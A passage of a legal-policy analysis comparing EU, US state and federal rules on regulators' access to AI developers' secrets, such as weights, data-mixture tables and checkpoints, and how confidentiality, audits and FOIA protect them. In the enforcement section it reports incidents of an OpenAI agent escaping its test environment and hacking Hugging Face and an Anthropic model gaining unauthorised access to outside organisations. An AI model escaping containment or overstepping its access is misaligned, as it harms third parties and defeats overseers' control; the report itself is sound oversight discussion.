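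The Commission has to issue a formal decision specifying the components it wants, the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing. Developers must remove any constraint that would "materially impede an appropriate evaluation".

Article 2 leaves open whether officials may remove a copy of the weights. "Access to model weights" could mean running tests on the developer's own servers or copying 200 GB of weights to a computer in Brussels. The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and Article 78 adds a test of strict necessity. A developer that offered a secure room and fast computers would have a good argument that the Commission did not need a copy.

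The provision most likely to worry a security team allows the Commission to require a developer to disable logging that could record what officials do with the model, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The Commission has a good reason to want this, because a developer that could read the test questions could train the model to pass them. But the same logs may be the company's best evidence of what an inspector opened or copied. Without them, if the weights leaked a year later, neither the company nor the Commission could show whether they had left through the inspection. One possible compromise is for the developer to stop recording questions and answers but keep measuring how much data leaves its network. The words "to the extent necessary" would allow this, but nothing in the regulation obliges the Commission to agree.

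### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. Developers may worry more about these experts than about officials, because rivals might want to hire people who can evaluate a frontier model.

Under Article 3 of the European Commission's regulation, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the developer under evaluation, or any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. Experts declare their interests and commit to keeping what they see confidential. They are also bound by Article 78's duties of strict necessity, security and deletion, and by Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids officials to reveal professional secrets even after they leave office. The Commission must assess an expert's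 security arrangements before the appointment and may end the appointment if those arrangements lapse.

A developer can raise concerns about an expert but has no veto. The Commission may dismiss an expert based on the developer's observations if those observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the person fails the Act's criteria. Experts must remain independent throughout their appointment. The larger gap is that Article 3 does not require them to tell anyone if they join a competitor the month after it ends. They would still have to keep the developer's secrets, but a breach could be as hard to prove as misuse of the file of failed trials.

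### The three items under European rules

Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model in the running example is finished and on sale in Europe, and the AI Office wants the architecture file, the data-mixture table and the halfway checkpoint.

The architecture file is the easiest to obtain. The standard documentation must already describe the architecture, and the Commission can ask for the file itself as additional information under Article 91 or as source code in an evaluation.

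The documentation must also say where the training data came from and how the developer selected and cleaned it, but this can be less detailed than a table showing the proportion of each source and the order in which the training run used them. The AI Office would have to request the table under Article 91 and explain why it was necessary. How much of the table it could justify requesting would depend on the purpose. The AI Office needs the sources to check a copyright policy, but probably not their order. It might well need the proportions and the order too if it were investigating why a model can give so much information about dangerous viruses.

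The Commission would rely on Article 92 to request the checkpoint, and the implementing regulation expressly mentions weights. But it entitles the Commission to the necessary "elements" of the model concerned, and a developer could argue that a half-trained version is a different model from the one on sale. The AI Office would have a stronger case if it gave a specific reason, such as finding the point in training at which a dangerous ability appeared. Even then, the strict necessity test would usually limit the request to the weights, since few safety questions seem to require an inspector to resume training.

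Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office has any authority over a model that is still in training. The Act's preamble, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024), excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before release. But *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure. The preamble adds that developers must comply once they release the model, so for a model meant for Europe, the dispute is mostly about when the AI Office may inspect it.

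### The confidentiality ring

Other companies may see some of the secrets the Commission holds if it starts proceedings that could lead to a fine. A company facing a fine has a right to defend itself, so it needs to know the evidence, which may include a competitor's secrets. Article 8 of the Commission's regulation handles this conflict with what competition lawyers call a confidentiality ring. This is a small named group, usually outside lawyers and experts, who may read secret documents on condition that they do not pass them on.

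Suppose the Commission accuses developer A of poor safety testing and has obtained developer B's test procedures for comparison. The process would run as follows:

1. The Commission sends A its preliminary findings. A has no access to the file before this.
2. A receives every document that the findings mention, with B's secrets blacked out.
3. A gives the Commission the names of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts. None of them may be employees of A.
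4. These people sign the terms of disclosure and read the full documents, either electronically or on the Commission's premises. They may not tell A what the blacked-out passages contain.
5. Within a week they may ask the Commission to prepare a version that A can read, or to admit more people to the ring. The Commission grants this only exceptionally, when A's defence cannot do without it.

If B refuses to cooperate with a request that the Commission considers well-founded, the Commission decides the terms itself. It can also withhold a document from the ring if the likely harm to B outweighs the document's importance to A's defence. Members of the ring may use what they read only in that case and in related proceedings under the AI Act. Any member who takes a job with A, or with another company in the same market, during the investigation or the following three years must report it and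 confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. The reporting rules on later jobs are therefore stricter for A's advisers than for the Commission's own experts.

A confidentiality ring protects long documents better than short ones. A technical expert who spends an afternoon reading B's mixture table can follow every term of the agreement and still remember the three largest proportions. For a table of a few kilobytes, the power to withhold the document may protect B better than a ring.

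A company that voluntarily gives the Commission material for these proceedings is treated as agreeing that the Commission may disclose it under these rules, so B might prefer to wait for a formal demand.

### Justifying a claim of secrecy

Under Article 9 of the European Commission's regulation, the Commission may require a developer to identify each passage it considers secret and justify the claim document by document. It can also ask for a redacted version with a short description of what each redaction covers. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

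The Commission can also reject a claim, either because the information is not secret or because there is "an overriding interest in its disclosure". It must tell the company first and allow one week for objections. If the company objects, the Commission may issue a reasoned decision that sets a disclosure date at least a week after it notifies the company of the decision. A secret could therefore lose its protection little more than two weeks after the first warning. The company would have to ask the EU courts to suspend the decision before the disclosure date, because winning later would not make the information secret again.

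The regulation does not define "overriding interest". The phrase might cover evidence that the accused company needs for its defence, or a danger that the public ought to know about. The definition also matters to the Commission, which may want to use the same document to prove its case.

Articles 8 and 9 apply only to proceedings that could end in a fine, and the Commission can request information and evaluate models without opening such proceedings. In an ordinary evaluation, the developer has to rely on Article 78 for confidentiality and, if outside experts take part, also on Article 3. A member of the public who wants a copy of the file has to request it under a separate law on access to EU documents.

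### CK v Dun & Bradstreet

In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered who should decide whether a company can withhold information as a trade secret. A phone company had refused CK a contract because of an automated credit score. CK used a right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's privacy law, to ask Dun & Bradstreet how it had produced the score. Dun & Bradstreet withheld part of the answer, saying it was a trade secret.

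*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) explains that the Court required the company to give the disputed information at least to a supervisory authority or a court. That body then weighs the secret against the person's right to information in each case and decides how much the person may see. National law can't set a blanket rule that trade secrets come first. The Court took a similar approach in *Antea Polska* (2022), a dispute over public contracts, where it required public buyers to check a bidder's claim of secrecy themselves and, where possible, to disclose the essential content in a neutral form.

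For an inspector, the most useful part of the ruling is that it required a company to show its secret to an authority, and weighed only how much anyone else may learn. *CK* therefore gives a developer little support for keeping the mixture table from the AI Office.

Margoni and King apply the ruling mainly to the public summary of training data that the Act requires. They argue that a developer claiming secrecy should have to prove that the summary would reveal a trade secret, and that the AI Office or a national authority should give a reasoned decision that courts can review. If the claim succeeds, the developer would still publish general information, such as the categories of data, the period they cover and the languages. Sensitive details, such as the exact composition of private datasets, would go only to the authorities. They also propose a public register of anonymised decisions to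 discourage companies from making excessive claims.

Their procedure is sensible, and Article 9 already contains much of it for cases that may lead to fines. It is less certain that the law now requires it for the public summary. CK had a personal right to an explanation under the GDPR. The AI Act's preamble says that the summary should help copyright holders and others to enforce their rights, but it doesn't give any of them an individual right to demand the data behind it. The Court could reasonably treat that difference as important.

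Margoni and King would also limit "confidential business information" in the Act to information that meets the tests for a trade secret, so that companies cannot interpret the phrase too broadly. Article 78 would then not protect a manager's email about late chip deliveries. The implementing regulation suggests a wider reading, because it protects "business secrets or other confidential information", and the word "other" would add very little if the two categories were identical. The wider reading also seems better for inspections, because a narrow one would give developers a reason to hold back ordinary internal documents.

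### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the Union and had found the AI Office very cooperative until then. The document was titled "Simple request for information", which he thinks understated what it was. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

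Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed the requests two days later in an interview in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission chose companies that had not published the summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models about security. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported requests to "dozens" of companies on September 1, the date some accounts give for them.

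The security questions covered how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, what access outside evaluators get, and how companies monitor a model's use after release. A full answer about theft would itself be a valuable secret, since it would show a thief which defences to expect. The AI Office would need to guard that answer as carefully as the weights, even if it revealed nothing about architecture or data.

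The Commission then asked about two incidents from the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it judged them insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for more information in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the Union, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

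Developers have not argued much in public. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. The main objection has come from legal experts, some of whom doubt that the Act covers incidents inside a laboratory, Bot Mutiny notes. Virkkunen responded that AI must remain under human direction and that the Commission would take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act, but this does not answer the legal point. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

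*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes other critics, who think the Commission is enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources. In a November letter that Uuk summarises, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the Act's strictest duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the Union to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including how much computing power a developer used and what its evaluations found. To do that, the AI Office would have to examine training logs and test the models, which would put much more strain on the secrecy rules than an exchange of letters has.

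## Secrecy clauses in American AI laws and bills

American officials have far weaker powers to inspect AI development than the AI Office. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, and members of Congress have proposed a federal one. The state laws make developers publish safety documents and send short reports to officials. None has an equivalent of Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which lets officials test the model itself. Their secrecy clauses therefore deal mostly with what a developer may leave out of its own documents.

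All three laws apply to a "frontier model", a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The 100-billion-parameter model in the running example would therefore cross the threshold only after an enormous amount of text:

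10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^11) ≈ 167 trillion tokens

A model with a trillion parameters that uses all of them for every token would cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The laws also count later fine-tuning towards the total. The rest of this section covers a developer whose training run is large enough to cross the threshold.

### The redaction clause

All three laws have almost the same redaction clause. The version in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, lets a developer redact documents it must publish when this is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

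None of the three laws defines a trade secret, so courts will have to take the definition from elsewhere. The clause also doesn't cover confidential business information that falls short of a trade secret. American law probably doesn't treat an embarrassing test result as a trade secret, so if a test showed that a model gives dangerous answers, the developer could not cite trade secrecy to remove the result from the summary of risk assessments that it publishes with a new model. It might still remove the passage on public safety grounds if the passage would help readers obtain the dangerous answers.

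Officials also receive two kinds of filing that developers don't publish. One is a report of a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury. The other is a regular summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks that the developer has found in using its own models internally. The main secrecy terms compare as follows:

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: Public Act 104-0538 |
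|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Developer may redact | Trade secrets; matters of cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything another law protects | Same | Same, including in the audit report |
| Developer must justify and keep | Character of and reason for each redaction; unredacted text for 5 years | Same | Same; full audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus 5 years |
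| Officials' right to unredacted versions | None | None, though the regulator can add reporting duties | None, though outside auditors have one |
| Exempt from public-records requests | Incident reports; internal-use risk reports; employees' warnings | Incident reports; internal-use risk reports; reports passed to other agencies | California's three, plus unredacted audit reports and auditors' papers |

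The redaction clause covers only documents that a developer publishes, so it gives no express right to redact the two confidential filings. Developers hardly need that right, because they write both filings themselves. An incident report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event was connected with the developer's internal use of a model. A developer can easily write that without mentioning the model's architecture.

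Officials may not even learn that a checkpoint was stolen. All three laws count stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death, bodily injury or another listed harm. A rival that copied the halfway checkpoint and quietly finished the run would cause none of these harms, so the developer would have no duty under these laws to tell the state.

### What officials may do with the filings

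California's Office of Emergency Services must restrict reports on internal use to staff with "a specific need to know". It may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets. Illinois has the same two rules. New York's rules are looser. Its regulator must take "reasonable" precautions rather than all necessary ones, and "may consider" trade secrets before sharing a report.

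These rules protect developers better against publication of their information than against new uses of it. None of the three laws limits the state to using a report for the purpose for which it was collected. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Latta of Ohio offered in June, includes such a limit. It would protect AI companies from competition law when they agree to delay a dangerous model. The companies would have to notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission, which could use the notices only to decide whether to challenge the agreement in court. The amendment would also exempt the notices from the federal Freedom of Information Act and leave officials no discretion to release them.

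California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public disclosure whether or not they contain trade secrets. The state constitution requires legislators to justify any limit on public access to records, and their justification was that releasing the reports might threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

### The access clause that New York dropped

New York came close to giving officials the unredacted documents. As lawmakers first approved it, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, required a developer to publish its safety protocol with redactions and send the same redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. If those officials asked for more, the developer had to let them read the protocol with redactions "only to the extent required by federal law". Federal trade-secret law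 does not prohibit lawful activity by a state, so a developer could not have kept its filtering rule from them just by calling it a trade secret.

That version also defined a trade secret, in words close to the federal definition. It required developers to keep records of their safety tests that were detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It counted the theft of model weights as a reportable incident even if no one had been injured, provided the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm.

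All of this was cut in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The compromise used much of California's wording but kept several of the original bill's provisions. Hochul signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

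The amended law still gives New York one way to get more information. The text (New York State Senate, 2026) creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it consider further "reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. The examples include sending safety frameworks to the office and providing more information after an incident. Requiring the unredacted framework would be a fairly natural use of this power, but a rule requiring checkpoints would be much harder to defend, because a checkpoint is not a report and is unlike any of the examples.

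If the office demanded unredacted frameworks, it would have to consider public requests for them. The Act's exemption covers incident reports, internal-use assessments, and reports that the office passes to other agencies. It doesn't mention new filings that the office might require by rule, so the office would have to rely on the general exemptions in New York's public-records law.

Even the existing exemption has a drafting error. It refers to internal-use assessments under section 1421 of the Act, but the duty to file summaries of those assessments is in section 1422. Illinois made a similar error when it exempted employees' reports under Section 30 of its law, although the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably treat both as drafting errors, but a journalist's lawyer could argue otherwise.

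### Illinois's auditors

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of SB 53 would have required them in California from 2030, with a high-level summary for the attorney general. Legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. A developer that fails to commission an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million,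 and up to $3 million for a later violation.

The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, but the developer may impose security rules to protect its secrets. It can require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and it can restrict taking notes, making copies, and keeping or removing material. The Act's provision on these rules mentions confidential business information as well as trade secrets, so they can protect more than the redactions can.

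The auditor gets access only to what is needed to check compliance with one section of the Act, which covers the safety framework, the public reports on new models, the summaries of internal risk and the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer's framework describes how it protects unreleased weights, the auditor would need to see access records and interview the security team, but would not need the weights. If the developer had claimed that it removed papers on dangerous viruses from its training data, the auditor would have a good reason to read the mixture table.

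On-premises review protects a checkpoint well. Like the EU's confidentiality ring, it protects a mixture table much less, because an expert can remember what the table says. The Act does not stop an auditor who has read the table from working for a rival the following year, and its financial-interest rule covers only the company under audit. A developer that wanted to limit an auditor's later work would have to do so in its confidentiality agreement, which an auditor with scarce skills might refuse to sign.

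Strict security rules also make the audit harder. The auditor's report must explain the methods used and the kind of information reviewed, assess the company's internal controls, and describe any material departure from the Act. An auditor who leaves without notes or copies may find it hard to defend a disputed finding six months later. The Act does not specify how strict the rules may be. But the developer must grant the access reasonably needed for the audit, so rules that made a serious audit impossible would probably break the law.

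### Who sees the audit report

The auditor's report can itself contain secrets, for instance if it explains which safeguard failed and why. Three clauses determine where it goes:

1. The developer keeps an unredacted copy.
2. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted version on its website. It sends the redacted version to the attorney general and to the Agency, which is the state's emergency management and homeland security body.
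3. If the Agency or the attorney general asks for access to the report, the developer must grant it "with redactions".

The third clause adds almost nothing to the second. It has the same place in the law as New York's abandoned access clause, but officials who use it get the same redacted version that is already on the company's website.

Another part of the Act exempts from the state's Freedom of Information Act "any unredacted version" of the audit report "in the possession of the Agency or the Attorney General", along with any of the auditor's notes and working papers that officials hold. This exemption seems to have been written on the assumption that officials might have these documents, although Illinois has given them no right to obtain them.

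The exemption is weak evidence of an implied right of access, even though legislators would have little reason to protect documents that the state could never hold. An exemption from a public-records law only determines what happens to a document after the state receives it, and the clause on access expressly allows redactions. The state could also receive an unredacted report without a right of access. A developer might hand it over voluntarily to settle a doubt, an employee might include it in a warning to the attorney general, or a court might order the company to produce it in a lawsuit.

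The lawsuit is probably the most important of these against a developer that does not want to cooperate. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the Act, and one ground is failure to publish or transmit a compliant document. A redaction has to be "necessary", so a report that redacts too much arguably does not comply. The attorney general could ask for the full text as evidence, and the developer has to keep that text for at least five years after it withdraws the model. But officials would have to sue before they had seen what was redacted. Several proposals would let them contest redactions more directly.

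The exemption may matter most because it makes voluntary disclosure safer. A company can show the attorney general a full report without giving newspapers a right to it. But the exemption covers the auditor's report and papers "prepared by a third party", so a mixture table that the company made itself and attached would not clearly be covered.

### The Great American AI Act

A federal law could replace all of these arrangements. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a discussion draft of such a law, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. The draft has a redaction right much like the states'. Its main addition is a system of licensed auditors called independent verification organisations.

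According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, CAISI would license these organisations and could revoke a licence for serious failures of independence or obsolete methods. Large developers would have to hire one to check that their safety framework is adequate and that they follow it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that the first audit would be due within a year of enactment, with further audits every six months. CAISI could order extra audits, for example after a safety incident. The auditors would see unredacted material, but developers could impose reasonable security rules and access limits to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

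Frequent audits by a small number of licensed firms create a trade-secret problem. The same experts might visit three competing laboratories in one year, and they could hardly forget at the third what they had learned at the first two. Supporters of the draft can point to its security rules and the threat of losing a licence. The security rules protect well against an auditor copying a checkpoint, but poorly against one giving a rival useful advice without quoting a document. Future of Privacy Forum also notes that the idea appeals to policymakers as a compromise between company self-assessment and direct government review. A developer that fears officials more than auditors might prefer it for that reason.

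The draft would also give officials more information than Illinois does. Licensed auditors would report directly to CAISI, whereas in Illinois the company redacts the report before sending it to the state. State attorneys general could also choose to receive all the audit reports. Dozens of offices might then hold copies under different public-records laws, so a federal statute would need its own rule on public requests to protect every copy equally.

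The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the laws of California, New York and Illinois most. Unlike the definitions in those state laws, the draft's definition of a critical safety incident does not require actual harm, so a developer might have to report a stolen checkpoint to CAISI even if nobody had been hurt.

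### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues turned one part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23, 2026. It would create "a uniform national standard" for transparency, audits and reports of catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists "risk-prevention mechanisms" among the things the bill would let a developer remove from its public report on a new model. This exemption is broader than any in the state laws, and a company could use it to withhold much of what it does to make a model safe. But developers would also have to keep unredacted copies and give them to the Under Secretary in charge of the scheme, according to *HR9925*, PolicyRisk's summary of the bill. Federal officials would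 then have the right to unredacted copies that New York dropped and Illinois withheld, while the public would probably see less.

The bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. Obernolte's separate bill to put CAISI into law cleared a committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed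 when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### The three items under state law

Suppose officials in each state ask the developer for the architecture file, the mixture table and the halfway checkpoint.

None of the three laws entitles them to the architecture file. The public report on a new model must cover its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. The developer does not have to state how many layers the model has, even in a redacted passage.

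Neither SB 53 nor California's separate law on training data, which xAI is challenging, lets an official ask for the proportions in the mixture table. The training data law requires a general public summary. In Illinois, an auditor might read the table to check a particular safety claim, but would report a conclusion about the claim and would not need to reproduce the table.

Officials are least likely to see the checkpoint. Large developers must describe how they secure unreleased weights, and in Illinois an auditor will check that they do so starting in 2028. An auditor who doubted a statement about the model's dangerous abilities might ask to test the model on the company's own computers, but no state official has the same right.

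All three laws leave officials' existing powers in place, so an attorney general investigating a developer for fraud, for example, might be able to demand any of the three items under another statute. The developer would then have less protection than for an ordinary incident report, because the special exemptions cover reports, warnings and auditors' papers but not checkpoints or architecture files. The state's ability to withhold a copy from the public would depend on the general exemptions in its public-records law.

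## Public-records requests for what the inspector holds

Once an agency has inspected a model, people outside government can ask to see what it found. In the United States, they can do this under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) without giving a reason. Reporters might want much of what CAISI holds. According to Tom's Hardware, it has completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

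Suppose a journalist asks CAISI for its test report on the unreleased 100-billion-parameter model in the running example, and for the halfway checkpoint it tested. Federal employees wrote the report, and the developer produced the checkpoint. The checkpoint is the more valuable secret, but CAISI can withhold it much more easily than the report.

### Whether the agency has a record

FOIA covers only "agency records". In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the Supreme Court held that material qualifies only if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. Control means that the agency came to possess the material through its official work. The report meets both conditions. The checkpoint may or may not, depending on how CAISI ran its tests.

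In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors with federal grants had collected data on about 1,000 diabetes patients, and critics of their findings wanted the raw records. The government had a right to obtain the data but had never exercised it. The Court held that the data were not agency records and that the agency did not have to obtain them. If CAISI tested the checkpoint by sending questions to the developer's servers, the journalist's request for the checkpoint would fail for the same reason, even if the claim to secrecy were weak. If CAISI copied the weights to a government drive, it would probably have to rely on an exemption to withhold them.

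To decide whether an agency controls a file, lower courts look at who may use and dispose of it, whether officials relied on it, and whether they keep it with the agency's own records. A developer that lent CAISI a locked server and took it back before anyone made a request would have a good argument that the agency no longer controlled the files on it. The argument would be weaker if a contractor held the copy for the agency. In *Burka* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., treated data tapes in a contractor's hands as agency records because the agency controlled the work.

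In August 2026, the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, and it has kept the framework secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that models under review would sit in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. If a federal agency runs those environments, both the model copies and the logs could become agency records.

Keeping material out of the inspector's possession protects a checkpoint better than it protects a data-mixture table, because an inspector can easily write down the table's figures. If an inspector reads the table at the developer's office and puts its largest proportions in a memo to colleagues, that memo is an agency record, even if the table never left the building.

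### How Exemption 4 defines a secret

Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets. It also covers "commercial or financial information" that the agency obtained from a person and that is "privileged or confidential".

According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, the appeals court in Washington uses a narrower definition of a trade secret than most other law. The information must be a plan, formula, process or device for making or processing goods, and must result from innovation or substantial effort. A data mixture fits this definition well because it is close to a recipe. The definition excludes facts about how a finished product performs, and the court refused to treat the features and performance of airbags as trade secrets. A checkpoint is harder to classify because it is both an unfinished product and the material for the finished one. Even if it is not a trade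 secret, the exemption's wider category should cover it.

For 45 years, withholding information in that wider category also required proof of harm. In *National Parks* (1974), the Washington court held that commercial information was confidential only if its release would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in the future, or cause "substantial harm" to the company's competitive position. Other courts adopted versions of this test.

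In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court discarded the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamps every year. The trial judge accepted that the figures could help competitors, but not that the harm would be substantial, and ordered their release. The Supreme Court reversed because the statute doesn't mention competitive harm. It held that information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A frontier developer can easily prove that it keeps information private by pointing to its existing access controls and confidentiality agreements.

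The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential, because the government had long promised the retailers secrecy. Judges in Washington have since required no assurance when a company submits information voluntarily. Judge Amit Mehta followed this approach in August 2026, in the opinion reproduced in LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026). An environmental group wanted documents that Tyson Foods had given the government to support a "climate friendly" label for beef. Mehta held that Tyson did not need an assurance because it had kept the documents secret itself.

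CAISI's testing is voluntary, so the same reasoning should protect the checkpoint. The question remains open for records that a future law requires developers to submit, which is a good reason for such a law to promise confidentiality explicitly. General official promises of transparency do not seem to remove protection. Baker Botts cites *Flyers Rights v. FAA* (2023), in which the D.C. Circuit held that such promises were not a warning that the FAA would release confidential information.

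Varadarajan (2024) argues in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* that the 2019 decision has made it easier for companies to hide damaging information about health, the environment and failures of oversight. That criticism applies strongly to a developer's own safety records and less to a report the government wrote.

### The tester's own findings

Federal agencies are not "persons" under FOIA, so Exemption 4 does not cover information that the government generated itself. In a 1969 case described in the Justice Department's guide, a court ordered the release of Veterans Administration tests of hearing aids. The hearing aids came from outside the government, but agency staff had tested them with their own expertise and equipment. CAISI's report seems similar to those tests if its staff wrote the questions, ran them and scored the answers.

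Developers would cite a 2004 Ninth Circuit decision about a raisin packing plant. Inspectors had recorded the weight, colour, sugar and moisture of the plant's raisins, and the court held that these observations came from the company. In *Flyers Rights*, the exemption also covered the regulator's comments on documents about Boeing's 737 MAX, because readers could have used the comments to work out what Boeing had submitted.

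These decisions are hard to reconcile, but they suggest how a court might divide the report. A passage that repeats the number of layers or quotes the developer's documents contains information from the developer. A finding from which an expert could infer the data mixture probably does too. A plain statement that the model answered 60 percent of a set of questions about viruses is more like the hearing-aid data. Agencies must release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so the journalist might receive the scores with the technical description blacked out.

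Unprotected information cannot always be separated from protected material. State Bar of Michigan's *Energy & Policy Inst. v. Tennessee Valley Auth* (2026) summarises a May ruling by the Sixth Circuit on records about industry groups to which a federal power company belonged. The court let the company withhold some information it might have contributed to, because nobody could reasonably separate its contribution from the protected material. The court also found that the company had wrongly withheld the substance of other documents.

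The information must also be commercial. Pillard (2023), writing for the appeals court in Washington, rejected the government's explanation for withholding the names of companies that supplied a drug for executions. The companies might have lost business if they were named, but that alone did not make their names commercial information. Test results are more likely to qualify, since the same court has treated reports on a product's good and bad attributes as commercial. Findings about a developer's internal compliance are less certain to qualify. In 2021 a New York judge refused to treat information about Volkswagen's compliance programme as commercial because the government had not shown that it was closely tied to matters such as sales or profits.

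If Exemption 4 fails, CAISI could try Exemption 5, which protects drafts and internal advice but would not normally protect a final statement of test results.

### Foreseeable harm

Congress made exemptions harder to use in 2016. An agency may now withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. As Jenner & Block (2022) note, the Supreme Court did not address this rule in the food-stamp case, so lower courts have had to decide how the rule and that ruling apply together.

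Courts first had to identify the interest that Exemption 4 protects. In 2019 a federal judge in California held, in a case about defence contractors, that it was confidentiality itself. On that view every release of confidential information causes harm, so the foreseeable-harm rule adds nothing. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the Second Circuit held instead that the exemption protects the commercial or financial interests of the company that supplied the information. Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of Competitive Harm* adds that the harm need not be substantial. Part of the old competitive-harm test has therefore returned, with a lower threshold.

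Judge Mehta's beef decision shows how a company can meet the foreseeable-harm requirement. A Tyson executive explained for each document how rivals could use it to copy the company's production methods without paying for the research. Tyson had since agreed not to make certain climate claims for five years unless experts supported them, but Mehta thought releasing the documents would still help competitors. A bare assertion of harm is not enough. In a case about the antibiotic Levaquin, also reproduced by LAW.co, a judge declined to uphold the Food and Drug Administration's withholdings because the government had offered no evidence of foreseeable harm.

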